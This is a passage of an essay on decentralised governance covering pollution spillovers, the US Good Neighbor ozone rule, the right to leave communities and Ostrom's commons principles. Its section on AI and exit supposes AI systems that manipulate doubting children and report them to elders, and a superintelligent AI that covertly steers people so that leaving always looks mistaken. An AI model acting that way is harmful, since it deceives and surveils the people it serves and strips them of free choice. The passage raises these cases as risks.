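If local governments ignore harm to their neighbours, rivers should be most polluted just before they flow out of a jurisdiction. Molly Lipscomb and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak tested this on Brazilian rivers in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (2017). Brazil repeatedly redrew its county boundaries, so the same stretch of river could be in the middle of a county one year and near its edge a few years later. They combined the changing maps with about 9,000 water-quality measurements from 321 monitoring stations. Pollution rose by 2.3% with each kilometre closer to the border where a river left a county. Within the last five kilometres, it rose by 18.6% per kilometre, enough to more than double over that distance.

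Lipscomb and Mobarak also found that splitting counties had almost no net effect on water quality, which weakens the case against small jurisdictions. Other effects of decentralisation, possibly including larger local cleanup budgets, offset the extra pollution at the borders.

Hilary Sigman's *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (2005) found a smaller effect in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency lets most states issue and enforce their own permits under the Clean Water Act. It compared water quality at the same river monitoring sites before and after upstream states gained this power. Water downstream of those states was about 4% worse, at an estimated cost of $17 million a year. Federal minimum standards still applied in every state, which may explain why the harm was modest.

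Air polluters show a similar pattern. In *Gone with the Wind* (2017), James Monogan, David Konisky and Neal Woods compared the locations of major American air polluters with those of other industrial plants. Factories of every kind cluster along rivers, which often form state borders, but air polluters were still significantly more likely than the other plants to be near a border that the wind blew towards, especially if their emissions were toxic. The result does not show whether state officials steered the polluters there or the companies chose these sites because they expected fewer complaints.

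Evidence from China implicates officials more directly. In 2001 the central government began pressing provinces to meet targets for reducing water pollution. Hongbin Cai, Yuyu Chen and Qing Gong (2016), in *Polluting Thy Neighbor*, followed counties along 24 major rivers from 1998 to 2008. After the targets were introduced, the county furthest downstream in each province had up to 20% more water-polluting activity than otherwise similar counties, and it collected pollution fees less strictly. Provinces apparently met the targets partly by moving pollution to places where it would harm their neighbours instead.

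All this evidence concerns pollution, and the studies measured different things, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared. But the direction of the effect is the same in three very different countries. An island choosing a site for a dangerous laboratory would face the same temptation to put it on the downwind shore.

### Lawsuits, standards, grants and compacts

The simplest remedy is to hold the polluter liable. In 1900 Chicago reversed its river so that its sewage flowed towards the Mississippi, and Missouri sued, blaming the sewage for typhoid in St Louis. Missouri lost in 1906 because it couldn't prove that the bacteria survived the 357-mile journey, and because its own towns also put sewage into the river. A year later Georgia won its case against two copper smelters just across the border in Tennessee, whose fumes were killing Georgia's forests. Liability works best in cases like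 Georgia's, where the source is close and the damage is visible.

Even with proof, a claim can fail because of which jurisdiction's law applies. In *International Paper Co. v. Ouellette* (1987), the Supreme Court held that Vermont residents could sue a New York paper mill over its discharges into Lake Champlain only under New York law. The Court reasonably wanted to avoid making a single mill satisfy the laws of every downstream state. Under the same rule, the farmer in the island example would lose, because the law on the Christian island lets power stations pollute without paying.

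Climate change is a harder case because everyone emits and suffers the effects. In 2011 the Supreme Court barred states from suing power companies over carbon dioxide under federal common law, because Congress had given the EPA authority to regulate those emissions. The EPA has since withdrawn from much of that role. In September 2026 it repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to rescind the rest (Jones, 2026, *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift*). Twenty-one states sued over the repeal (Daly and McDermott, 2026, *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions*). The Court was then preparing to hear a case in which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want oil and gas companies to help pay for climate damage.

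Central standards avoid the need to trace each injury to its source, but they can push more harm onto neighbors if they measure only local conditions. The Clean Air Act of 1970 judged states mainly by the air around their own monitors, which taller chimneys could improve by sending smoke farther away. The legal scholar Richard Revesz found that the United States had two chimneys over 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

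Measuring pollution at the border gives better incentives. China later made officials' promotion depend partly on river quality where rivers left their provinces. *Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (Matthew Kahn, Pei Li and Daxuan Zhao, 2015) found that the pollutants covered by the new criteria declined at provincial boundaries, while heavy metals, which the criteria left out, did not. A border standard suits communities with different values because it limits what leaves a community without regulating how people live inside it, but officials will tend to neglect anything it doesn't measure.

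A grant can achieve the same result by paying for the part of the benefit that goes to outsiders. In the model with m's of 4 and 2 and a k of 0.25, the centre would cover one seventh of the first community's spending and 40% of the second's. The second gets more help because a larger share of the benefit from its spending goes to its neighbour. A community could therefore attract a bigger grant by pretending to care less than it does. Grants can also cost more than they seem to be worth. David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro (2019) studied federal grants for American sewage plants in *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*. The grants made rivers cleaner, and cities did not simply use them to replace their own spending. But making one mile of river fit for fishing cost about $1.5 million a year, and nearby house prices rose by less than the grants cost, though house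 prices leave out some benefits, including those to people further downstream.

States can also make a compact, a binding agreement that usually needs the consent of Congress and then has the force of federal law. Eight states signed one in 1948 to clean up the Ohio River. When West Virginia's auditor refused to pay the state's share, the Supreme Court held in 1951 that the state could not release itself from the agreement. But the compact's commission cannot enforce an order against a polluter unless most of the commissioners from the polluter's state agree, so an upstream state can protect its own industry.

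The Delaware River compact of 1961 is stronger. The governors of four states and a federal representative decide most questions by majority vote, and in 2021 their commission banned fracking for gas throughout the river basin. States are less willing to accept such terms because they may be outvoted. Compacts are also hard to adapt when conditions change, as the seven states that share the Colorado River have found. In 2023 the Supreme Court allowed New Jersey to leave a compact with New York that had no rule about withdrawal, so states that want a lasting agreement must write one in. Independent islands could sign similar treaties but would have no supreme court to enforce them.

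### The good neighbor rule

American smog law combines several of these ideas. Ozone, the main ingredient of smog, forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and other gases, which can drift across several states before they react. Connecticut Public (2024) quotes the EPA as finding that 90% to 95% of the ozone at monitors in southwest Connecticut comes from other states. Connecticut could therefore fail the federal standard of 70 parts per billion even if it closed all its factories.

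The Clean Air Act's "good neighbor" provision therefore requires each state to have a plan that stops its emissions from contributing significantly to such failures elsewhere. If the plan is inadequate, the EPA must write one for the state. EPA's *Interstate Transport Plan Review for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS* (2026) describes the agency's method:

1. It identifies monitors that will probably have trouble meeting the standard.
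2. It models how much ozone each upwind state adds at those monitors and excuses states below a threshold.
3. It weighs costs against improvements in air quality to decide which of the remaining emissions count as significant.
4. It requires permanent, enforceable limits on those emissions.

Under the third step, the EPA has generally asked for the cheapest reductions first, wherever they are. This keeps the total cost down, and the Supreme Court approved the approach in 2014. Each state's duty therefore depends partly on what reductions cost in other states.

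In February 2023 the EPA rejected all or part of 21 states' plans. The following month it issued its own Good Neighbor Plan, which limited nitrogen oxides in 23 states from power plants and, for the first time, from other industries. Regional courts soon suspended the rejections for 12 of those states, which took them out of the plan. Ohio, Indiana, West Virginia and several industries asked the Supreme Court to suspend what remained of the plan.

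The Court did so by five votes to four in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). According to Harvard EELP's *Air Transport Rules*, the majority thought the EPA had not reasonably explained whether its cost calculations would still hold if some states left the programme. The dissenters accused the majority of acting without fully examining the law and the record. The ruling did not question the duty of upwind states to reduce their pollution. But the EPA reports that it then suspended the plan in the remaining 11 states as well, so its failure to explain what would happen if some states left led to all of them being released. The agency gave its explanation that December, a few weeks before the administration changed.

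The new administration announced in March 2025 that it would roll the plan back. In January 2026 the EPA proposed to approve the plans of eight states, including five that it had rejected three years earlier. One reason was a higher threshold for the second step. The EPA had counted any state that added at least 0.70 parts per billion, but now proposed to count only those that added at least 1. The EPA estimates that the higher threshold still captures 70% of all upwind ozone, compared with 77% under the lower one. It also points out that states had relied on its 2018 guidance, which said that 1 might be acceptable, and that two appeals courts had ruled against the agency partly for disregarding that guidance.

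The argument about reliance is reasonable, but a national average doesn't show what the change could do to a particular town. If five upwind states each added 0.9 parts per billion, the total would be 4.5, and none of them would have to do anything. Several states and industry groups praised the proposal, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Applaud EPA’s Move to Approve Ozone Pollution Plans* (2026). A lawyer quoted in Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA Unveils Proposal to Revoke Parts of Good Neighbor Plan* (2026) said the proposal abandoned people to pollution that they "did not create and cannot control".

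The proposal influenced the courts before it was final. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, withdrew an earlier opinion and threw out the EPA's rejection of Texas's plan, citing the agency's change of approach. In July it refused to reconsider its ruling against Louisiana, which it had decided on procedural grounds. The EPA said it would deal with the other states separately. By then, the Good Neighbor Plan's limits had not applied anywhere since late 2024, although EPA's *Interstate Transport for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS* notes that limits under an older ozone standard continue. The original deadline for states to submit their plans was October 2018.

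The EPA has authority over nearly all the states that send ozone to Connecticut, so its jurisdiction is close to the match Olson wanted. Yet two administrations applied the same statute to much the same modelling and reached opposite results. This resembles the legislature in Besley and Coate's model, where the outcome depends on who holds power, though officials may also honestly disagree about how much cleaner air is worth.

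### What AI monitoring could add

Missouri lost its case in 1906 because nobody could trace bacteria down a river. The EPA's models already estimate each state's share of ozone pollution in fractions of a part per billion, but the dispute over ozone continues. Better attribution would help more where polluters are small, numerous or hidden, or where the people measuring pollution have a reason to cheat.

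Cheating of that kind seems to be common. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and colleagues, 2022) examines China's replacement of manual air-pollution readings with automatic monitors that reported directly to the central government. Cities switched on different dates, and the paper compares readings just before and just after each switch. Reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, which suggests that local officials had been understating them.

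Monitoring that covers only some places or times can lead to weaker pollution control where or when no one is measuring. Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, found that factories just upstream of a water-monitoring station discharged over 57% less of a key pollutant than factories just downstream, whose waste the station could not detect. Something similar happens in American cities, where many air monitors ran only every sixth day. Eric Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air was worse on the days between.

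AI could fill many of these gaps by searching satellite images and sensor readings that no agency has the staff to examine. It can also help agencies choose which sites to inspect. In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (2018), Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks used past records to predict which American facilities would fail a water-pollution inspection. They estimated that inspecting the riskiest sites would uncover over seven times as many violations. With each state's inspection budget fixed and every facility given some chance of a visit, they estimated that inspections would still uncover twice as many. These estimates rely on historical data, and polluters might adapt once they knew how the system chose sites.

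AI might also help a central government learn what each community wants, which would weaken Oates's assumption that central rules must be uniform. A benevolent government could use that knowledge to get closer to the best row of the table, but a government captured by one group could use it to work out the least it had to give everyone else.

Governments must also want the information. Jones reports that the EPA has proposed ending greenhouse-gas reporting for 46 of the 47 source types now required to report. Satellites and cheap sensors let downwind states and private groups collect some of this evidence themselves, but they would still need a court or agency to accept it.

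Closed communities may regard constant observation from outside as an intrusion. Monitors at the border are easier to accept because they record only what leaves, and they are usually enough for smoke and sewage. But neighbours would need inspectors or sensors inside the community to guard against an accident at a virus laboratory, and its members would have to agree to let them in.

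## The right to leave: what exit protects and what it costs

A community that turns inspectors away still has to keep its members. Most proposals for many coexisting communities, including Nozick's framework and Alexander's archipelago, rely on the right to leave in two ways. It puts pressure on those who govern, because a badly run community should lose members, and it protects individuals, because anyone mistreated should be able to escape. Departures can put pressure on leaders even if only some members are able to leave, but a mistreated member is protected only if that person is able to leave.

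### Moving as a kind of vote

The standard economic account of exit comes from Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*. It starts from a puzzle about goods such as parks and police. A government that asks people how much they want a park, and taxes them accordingly, will get false answers, because anyone who plays down their interest pays less and enjoys the park anyway. But people who are choosing where to live reveal what they want. A parent picks a suburb that spends heavily on schools, a golfer picks one with a municipal course, and each accepts the taxes that go with it. Tiebout's model makes seven assumptions:

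- People can move freely and will go wherever suits them best.
- They know how communities differ in taxes and services.
- They have many communities to choose from.
- Jobs do not tie anyone to a place. Everyone might as well be living on dividends.
- One community's services neither help nor harm another.
- Each pattern of services has an ideal population, at which the cost per resident is lowest.
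- Communities below that size try to attract residents, and communities above it try to lose some.

AI abundance could make the model's assumption about jobs nearly true for the first time. But like Nozick's thought experiment, the model leaves out spillovers, so sorting can give every island the parks it wants without reducing the smoke that drifts between islands.

Few people know much about taxes in towns they don't live in, but the model may still hold. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* uses a survey of over 500 households to argue that a minority of well-informed movers can keep local governments competitive for everyone, just as a few careful shoppers keep a supermarket's prices down. This is plausible for rubbish collection, which a town cannot easily make worse only for residents who never compare towns. It does not apply to treatment that varies from person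 to person, such as domestic violence, because a violent husband has no reason to stop when other couples are thinking of moving.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that easy exit can weaken voice, by which he meant complaining, voting or organising to change things from inside. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries were taking their customers. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railways lost their most useful critics, and public money covered the lost revenue. But easy exit can also strengthen voice, since managers listen to people who might leave.

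In East Germany, exit first weakened protest and later strengthened it. For years the government got rid of critics by letting them leave for West Germany or forcing them to. But when tens of thousands left through Hungary in 1989, the departures encouraged others to demonstrate, and some crowds chanted that they were staying. Hirschman wrote in 1993 that exit and voice had worked together in that case.

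### Kukathas and Okin

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas has gone furthest in relying on exit. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) explains that in his book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), leaving is a person's only fundamental right, and every other right either derives from it or is granted by the community. On this view, a community need not value freedom, and the state may not reform it, but nobody may force a member to stay. In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, Kukathas (2001) also denies communities subsidies, protected status and any exemption from the law on cultural grounds, so much of what a community may do to its members depends on what the general law forbids.

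He was replying to the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin, who had made three objections. First, leaving groups alone keeps their existing elites, usually men, in power. Second, if girls learn from birth that they are inferior, their acceptance of a custom is evidence of the group's power over them and does little to justify the custom. Third, much coercion happens inside the family, where the authorities rarely see it. Kukathas had said that a court may annul a forced marriage if the bride appeals. Okin thought parents would take this to mean that they could force a daughter to marry as long as they got away with it.

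Okin developed the point about exit in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). Girls in many traditional groups get less schooling than boys, marry younger, and grow up believing that their worth lies in serving a family. The people with the most reason to leave are therefore often the least able to. By Hirschman's argument, leaders also have little reason to listen to someone who plainly cannot leave. Okin's remedy was a "realistic" right of exit. According to *Multiculturalism and Feminism*, she held that a liberal state should tolerate a group's discrimination against women only if the women are truly free to leave and build another life.

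Fagan gives an example from Sawitri Saharso's research on abused Hindustani wives in the Netherlands. Dutch law let them divorce like anyone else. But they had grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband and that marriage made her a mature woman, and coming home would disgrace their parents. Fagan distinguishes three obstacles to leaving: an outright prohibition, a foreseeable punishment such as banishment, and the loss of an identity built around the community. A legal right to leave deals with the first and perhaps the second. His point is that leaving can be much harder for some people than for others, even when they have the same right to do it. He does not claim that culture makes up the whole of anyone's identity, and some of these women did leave.

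Kukathas concedes most of this. He writes that elites will usually dominate and that families will bully daughters into bad marriages. But he doubts that a stronger state would help, because people who can capture power in a small group are also better placed than its weaker members to capture power at the centre. He also thinks officials who dismiss a woman's stated wishes as mere conditioning take away what voice she has. In his hardest case, a bride dislikes the match but sincerely believes she has a duty to obey, and he cannot see what a state could do for her. He cites Australia's removal of Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families, often by officials who meant well, as a warning about states that try to remake a culture.

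That history is a strong argument against taking children away to change how a people lives, but a much weaker one against a refuge for battered wives or a rule that girls must finish school, neither of which requires an official to decide whose preferences are authentic. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, similarly argues that theorists have offered minority women a false choice between state intervention and exit, partly because they overlook the state's role in making these women vulnerable. Kukathas later wrote, in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), that the nature and scope of the right to leave depend on the group, the society outside it and the position of the person who wants to leave. This brings him closer to Okin on the facts, but they still disagree about what a state should do.

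### Schooling and property

A community can make it hard for members to leave without physically stopping them, for example by limiting their education. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but three fathers from Amish congregations kept theirs, aged 14 and 15, at home after eighth grade because they believed high school would draw the children away from the faith. The state fined each father $5. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court sided with the parents. Chief Justice Warren Burger thought that young people who left the Amish would manage well enough because they had farming skills and habits of hard work.

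Justice William Douglas dissented in part. Only one of the children had testified about her own wishes, and he pointed out that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer. His objection applies to more than the school-leaving age, because a right of exit assumes an adult who compares life inside a community with life outside it, but children learn their standards of comparison from the people they may one day want to leave. Halley argues in *Culture Constrains* that upbringing implants a culture in a child. Outsiders raise their children in a culture too, so no upbringing is neutral. The practical issue is how much a child must learn to have a real chance of living elsewhere.

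A community can also make it hard to leave through its property rules. The Hutterites are a Christian group whose farming colonies own everything in common. When some members of a colony in Manitoba joined another church, the colony expelled them, and they sued for a share of the assets. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them because they had accepted rules under which anyone who left the faith gave up any claim. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon, the only dissenter, thought that freedom of religion must include the freedom to change religion, and that people don't have that freedom if converting means losing everything.

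Kukathas's theory gives the Hofers little help. They were free to leave, and he does not excuse people from contracts on cultural grounds. But adults who make an informed choice to join a colony are in a different position from people born in one, who may make the same promise before they have seen any other life.

### What held people in the kibbutz

The Israeli kibbutz is a good test of how much property matters. Its members shared their income equally and owned almost nothing privately, but they mixed with other Israelis in the army and could move to a city. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) models the kibbutz as a kind of insurance that people join before they know how much they will be able to earn.

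Suppose that half the members turn out to produce 10 a year and half 4, and that the shared property yields another 1 for each member. Equal sharing gives everyone 8, so the high producers leave because they can earn 10 outside. If the property instead yields 3 per member, everyone gets 10 and nobody gains by leaving. Members who leave forfeit their share of the property, which gives high producers a reason to stay. As Abramitzky put it in Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, leavers keep their brains, but "you can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool."

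The evidence fits the model well. Over 20% of members left between 1983 and 1995, most leavers were between 20 and 40, and educated and skilled members were the most likely to go. Richer kibbutzim lost fewer people. A kibbutz's socialist commitment, which Abramitzky measured partly by how its members voted, did not explain its exit rate. A financial crisis in the 1980s helps show that wealth was the cause, because it hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, largely depending on when they had borrowed. Afterwards, the richer kibbutzim stayed more equal. A one-standard-deviation rise in wealth raised the chance that a kibbutz still shared income fully from about 14% to 26%. The figures on leavers cover only twelve years, and *Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, which discusses Abramitzky's later book, advises care in extending them to other decades.

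Kibbutzim also used education to discourage members from leaving. For many years they discouraged university study, and when they relaxed, they favoured subjects such as agronomy over law, which would have earned a member more in Tel Aviv. The kibbutz movement was secular and believed in free exit, yet it used both methods, while Yoder's community and Hofer's had each used only one.

A law could require communities to pay members who leave. In the example, if each person who left received 1 a year, the shared property would have to yield 4 per member instead of 3 to keep the high producers. A poorer community would have to pay its most productive members more or lose them. Guaranteed payments make leaving easier but equal sharing harder to maintain. That tradeoff seems fair for people born into the community, but the case for it is weaker for adults who chose to join.

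### Leaving the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox

Amish children are not full members until they choose baptism, usually around age 20. Someone who leaves before then can generally stay on good terms with the family, but a baptised member who leaves may face shunning. *An Amish Paradox* (2010), Charles Hurst and David McConnell's study of a large settlement in Ohio, reports that the strict Andy Weaver group keeps about 97% of its children, the Old Order about 86% and the more relaxed New Order about 60%. Schooling also seems to matter. In Indiana, the sociologist Thomas Meyers found that Amish people who had attended public schools were more likely to leave than those who had attended Amish schools.

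These figures don't show whether people stay because they are happy. They may stay because a strict group gives them a richer life, or because it leaves them less prepared for any other. Parents who choose Amish schools are also probably stricter at home, so the schools may not fully explain why people stay. But the pattern is evidence against the idea that people are most likely to leave the communities that restrict them most.

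Research on people who leave ultra-Orthodox Judaism relies mainly on interviews and volunteers, so it is better evidence of the hardships of leaving than of how many people want to leave. The psychologist Joel Engelman and his colleagues compared leaving to immigration, because leavers have to learn a new language, way of dressing and set of manners, sometimes without leaving the city they grew up in. Yochonon Lowen, who left a Hasidic community near Montreal, and his wife sued Quebec for failing to ensure they got a basic education. In 2020 a judge declined to rule that the province had broken the law, partly because it had since tightened its supervision of schools like theirs.

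Parents may also stay in a community because leaving could mean losing custody of their children. Chavie Weisberger, a Hasidic mother in New York, agreed when she divorced to raise her children in the faith. After she came out as a lesbian and stopped being observant, a trial court gave their father custody. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2017, holding that the agreement could not require her to pretend to be religious.

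### Augsburg and Westphalia

The right to leave has long been used to keep peace between religions. After decades of conflict between Catholic and Lutheran princes in the Holy Roman Empire, the Peace of Augsburg (1555) let most princes choose between the two faiths for their territories. Subjects who disagreed with the choice could sell their property, pay any dues they owed, and move with their families. This was one of the first written guarantees of a right to emigrate, and it was designed for much the same purpose as exit in an archipelago.

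The settlement kept a rough peace inside the Empire for about sixty years, but it had serious gaps. It left out Calvinists, whose faith several princes soon adopted, and Anabaptists, who included the Hutterites. Catholics insisted that a prince-bishop who changed his religion must give up his lands, but Lutherans never agreed, and war broke out after the archbishop of Cologne converted in 1582 and tried to keep his. Princes also treated the right to leave as a power to expel. The right to sell up did little for a farmer whose wealth was in his fields when he had to sell quickly and many neighbours were selling too.

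Religiously mixed towns also had conflicts. In Donauwörth, a mostly Lutheran city, a crowd attacked a Catholic procession in 1606. The Empire's authorities told the Catholic duke of Bavaria to restore order, and he occupied the city and kept it. Protestants concluded that the imperial courts and assembly would not protect them, and many of their princes formed an armed alliance in 1608. The Thirty Years' War began ten years later with a revolt in Bohemia. Emigration rights could not have prevented the war, because the princes were fighting over land, offices and control of the Empire.

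The Peace of Westphalia (1648) relied less on exit. It recognised Calvinists and fixed public worship in most territories as it had stood in 1624, so a prince who converted could no longer make his subjects convert too. If the ruler tolerated them, dissenters without a right to public worship could pray at home and send their children to schools elsewhere. Rulers who wanted dissenters to leave had to give them years to prepare, at least three for those who converted after the treaty. On religious questions, Catholics and Protestants in the imperial assembly met separately and had to agree, so neither could outvote the other.

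These terms still depended on rulers keeping them. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered about 20,000 Protestants to leave, many within days. He avoided the three-year rule by calling them rebels. Frederick William I of Prussia took in most of them because he needed farmers after plague had emptied much of East Prussia.

### What leavers do to other communities

Exit often hurts the place people leave and helps the place they go, as it did with Salzburg and Prussia. The economist Erik Hornung found that Prussian textile factories were more productive in towns where Huguenots, the Protestants who fled France after 1685, had settled. Leaving is itself a spillover because it affects people who stay behind and haven't agreed to it, such as patients who lose their doctor. After their crisis, most kibbutzim moved away from equal sharing, which in Abramitzky's account they had to do to keep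 productive members. Much of the loss fell on unskilled members, who had relied on the productive members' earnings.

Departures change a community's politics too. If 4,000 of its 10,000 members want reform and half of these leave, the reformers' share falls from 40% to 25%. Those who leave may be much happier, but reformers who could not go, perhaps because of children or age, have lost allies. Departures also add to the political sorting between communities that worries Gerken and Holtzblatt. Whether this sorting is bad depends partly on what one wants from separate communities, since an archipelago is meant to let people sort by values.

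Newcomers can burden the communities they join. Tiebout imagines a town whose residents want 500 yards of beach for 13,000 people. If the beach is 600 yards long, the town can take 2,600 more people before the beach is more crowded than residents want. He observes that towns limit their numbers through zoning laws and informal agreements among estate agents. Kibbutzim voted on applicants after a trial of a year or two, partly because equal sharing attracts people who expect to earn little. A strict community that newcomers could outvote has even more reason to choose its members.

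If every community may refuse newcomers, a right to leave can be worthless. Fagan asks about the wives in his example, "exit into what?" The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to leave any country but no general right to enter another. In 1939 the liner *St. Louis* carried more than 900 Jewish refugees from Hamburg to Havana. Germany had let them go, but Cuba admitted only 28 and the United States none. The ship therefore took most of the others back to Europe, where 254 of them later died in the Holocaust.

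*Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* argues that states should keep a narrow right of exit, enough to protect basic human rights, and add ways into the wider society. In an archipelago, at least one place would have to accept anyone, whatever their beliefs or skills. Its residents would deserve help with the cost, because otherwise the most welcoming community would pay to support people the others had failed. Charging the community that people leave would give it a reason to stop them, though charging it might seem fairer.

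### How AI could change the cost of leaving

AI should ease several of the difficulties that leavers face now. Cheap housing and food would matter most to people who leave with nothing, as the Hofers did. Someone like Lowen could learn mathematics and English from a patient AI tutor that speaks Yiddish, and a wife who is afraid to ask anyone she knows about divorce could ask an AI system in private. These gains depend on access. Many ultra-Orthodox Israelis already use rabbi-approved "kosher" phones that block the internet, and a community could also approve an AI system that never mentions a refuge.

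AI may make an upbringing harder to escape. A closed community's teachers have limited time and sometimes give poor answers to a doubting child. An AI tutor could answer every question from within the faith, detect the first signs of doubt and adjust its lessons to each child. AI already persuades adults better than elite debaters do. The same system could report doubts to parents or elders, who could then discover that a girl was planning to leave before she had the chance. None of this would break a rule against holding members by force, so a right of exit would also need to protect some private communication with outsiders, for children as well as adults.

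Abundance can raise the cost of leaving, depending on who owns the AI systems that produce it. In the kibbutz model, members stay when they get more inside than they could earn outside. Suppose AI replaces most skilled work, so that a member who could once earn 10 a year outside can now earn only 1, while the community's AI systems pay each resident 30. Leaving then costs 29 a year, and even a badly treated member may stay. If everyone instead receives a basic income wherever they live, abundance makes leaving cheap. Tiebout assumed that residents lived on dividends, and his model works only if they keep those dividends when they move.

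Even members who have money could be unable to leave a community if an AI system is much more capable than they are. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, liberal pluralism assumes that people can still leave when a superintelligent AI, or whoever controls one, could easily stop them. A much more capable system could block them openly, or it could arrange matters so that leaving always looked like a mistake. In the second case, neither the member nor an outside observer might be able to tell.

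The survey adds that exit becomes unclear for digital minds. A digital mind may run on hardware that somebody else owns, in which case it can leave only if that host transfers it and another host agrees to run it. If the first host sends a copy and keeps the original running, one mind has left and another remains. Requiring hosts to transfer a mind on request and delete the version left behind might be a partial safeguard, but it would not help contented digital servants that were built never to request a transfer.

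Travellers to another star may also reach a place quite unlike the one they chose. The latest news from a settlement 50 light years away is 50 years old. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 500 years to get there, so the travellers would arrive 550 years after the events that persuaded them to go. Unlike Tiebout's movers, they would not know what their destination offered and could not move again if it disappointed them. Any community that had promised to take them in might no longer exist.

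## Polycentric governance: Ostrom's principles and the evidence for them

A family that moves to another community may still draw its water from the same aquifer as the community it left. Communities that share a river, a fishery or the air need some way to agree on limits, and a single government over all of them is only one option.

Polycentric governance has many formally independent decision centres. The political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren developed the idea with Charles Tiebout, the economist who modelled moving house as a kind of vote. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) wrote about American cities, where reformers complained of "organized chaos" among overlapping towns, school boards and water districts. The reformers wanted to merge these into one large government, which the article nicknamed "Gargantua".

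The article replied that different public services work best at different scales, and that a small town can get the savings of a large organisation without joining one. Lakewood, for example, a Los Angeles suburb that became a city in 1954, chose its own services and bought many of them, including policing, from the county.

In polycentric governance, each centre has its own authority, whereas a central government that delegates power to towns can take it back. Separate governments form a polycentric system only if they compete, make contracts with each other or take disputes to a shared forum such as a court, so that each can roughly predict what the others will do. Two islands that ignore each other's smoke are merely fragmented. The political scientist Michael McGinnis leaves orderly results out of his definition of polycentricity because nobody can presume they will follow.

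### The eight design principles

Elinor Ostrom, who was married to Vincent and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage common-pool resources, such as fisheries and aquifers. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. They are prone to overuse because someone who catches an extra fish gets the whole fish, while everyone shares the loss to the stock. Many economists had concluded that only state control or private ownership could prevent overuse.

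In *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990), she examined groups that had managed without either, some of them for centuries, including Swiss and Japanese mountain villages and Spanish and Philippine irrigators. Their rules varied a great deal, but she identified eight features behind their success:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Otherwise, outsiders can take whatever the members save.
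2. The rules fit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more. Farmers in Alicante, who have a dam, can bid for hours of water at a Sunday auction because they know how much is stored. In nearby Valencia, which lacks such storage, they take turns. In both places, those who receive the most water pay the highest fees.
3. Most users can help change the rules. They are usually the first to notice when a rule has stopped working.
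4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to them, so users can dismiss a guard who slacks. Spanish water guards keep part of the fines, and the patrols in some Japanese villages keep the sake they collect from offenders.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences. A heavy fine for someone who broke a rule in an emergency may turn a mostly honest user into a resentful one.
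6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, before a quarrel over what a rule means becomes an excuse for ignoring it.
7. Outside governments let users make their own rules. If they don't, anyone who loses a local argument can ask officials to overturn the result.
8. In larger systems, small groups deal with local matters and belong to bigger bodies that deal with problems crossing their boundaries.

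Theorists had doubted that users would police each other, since the person who confronts a cheat bears the burden and everyone shares the benefit. Ostrom found that good rules can make policing take very little effort. When farmers take turns with irrigation water, the next in line is already waiting at the gate and will object if the previous farmer runs over. By watching each other, users also learn whether others are following the rules, which they need to know before deciding whether to keep following them. She borrowed the political scientist Margaret Levi's account of taxpayers, who pay fairly willingly as long as they believe that others pay too, and who believe it partly because evaders face punishment. On this view, even a small fine is useful because it reassures everyone else. Ostrom called her list of principles speculative and would not say that any of them was strictly necessary.

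### From a pumping race to a watermaster

In the first half of the twentieth century, California law encouraged people around Los Angeles to overuse their groundwater. Landowners had first claim to the water beneath their land, and cities and water companies could take only the surplus. But anyone who openly took more than the surplus for five years gained a right to keep taking it. Landowners who sued while a surplus remained would lose, but if they waited too long, they would already have lost the right. Nobody knew how much water the basins could supply. Lawyers told their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later.

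The Raymond Basin covers 40 square miles beneath Pasadena and several smaller cities. Pasadena pumped as much water as all the other users combined. From 1914 to 1923 it caught floodwater and let it sink into the ground, although its rivals could pump out what it had saved. By the 1930s it was no longer willing to help them for nothing. It tried to negotiate a joint reduction in pumping, failed, and in 1937 sued Alhambra and 30 other users.

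The court asked a state agency to investigate. The agency's draft report, which took until 1943 and cost about $53,000, found that users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could safely yield 21,900. (An acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) The rivals now had a single authoritative account of the problem. The lawsuit also meant that if they failed to agree, a judge would decide who had to stop pumping, whereas before they would have gone back to pumping.

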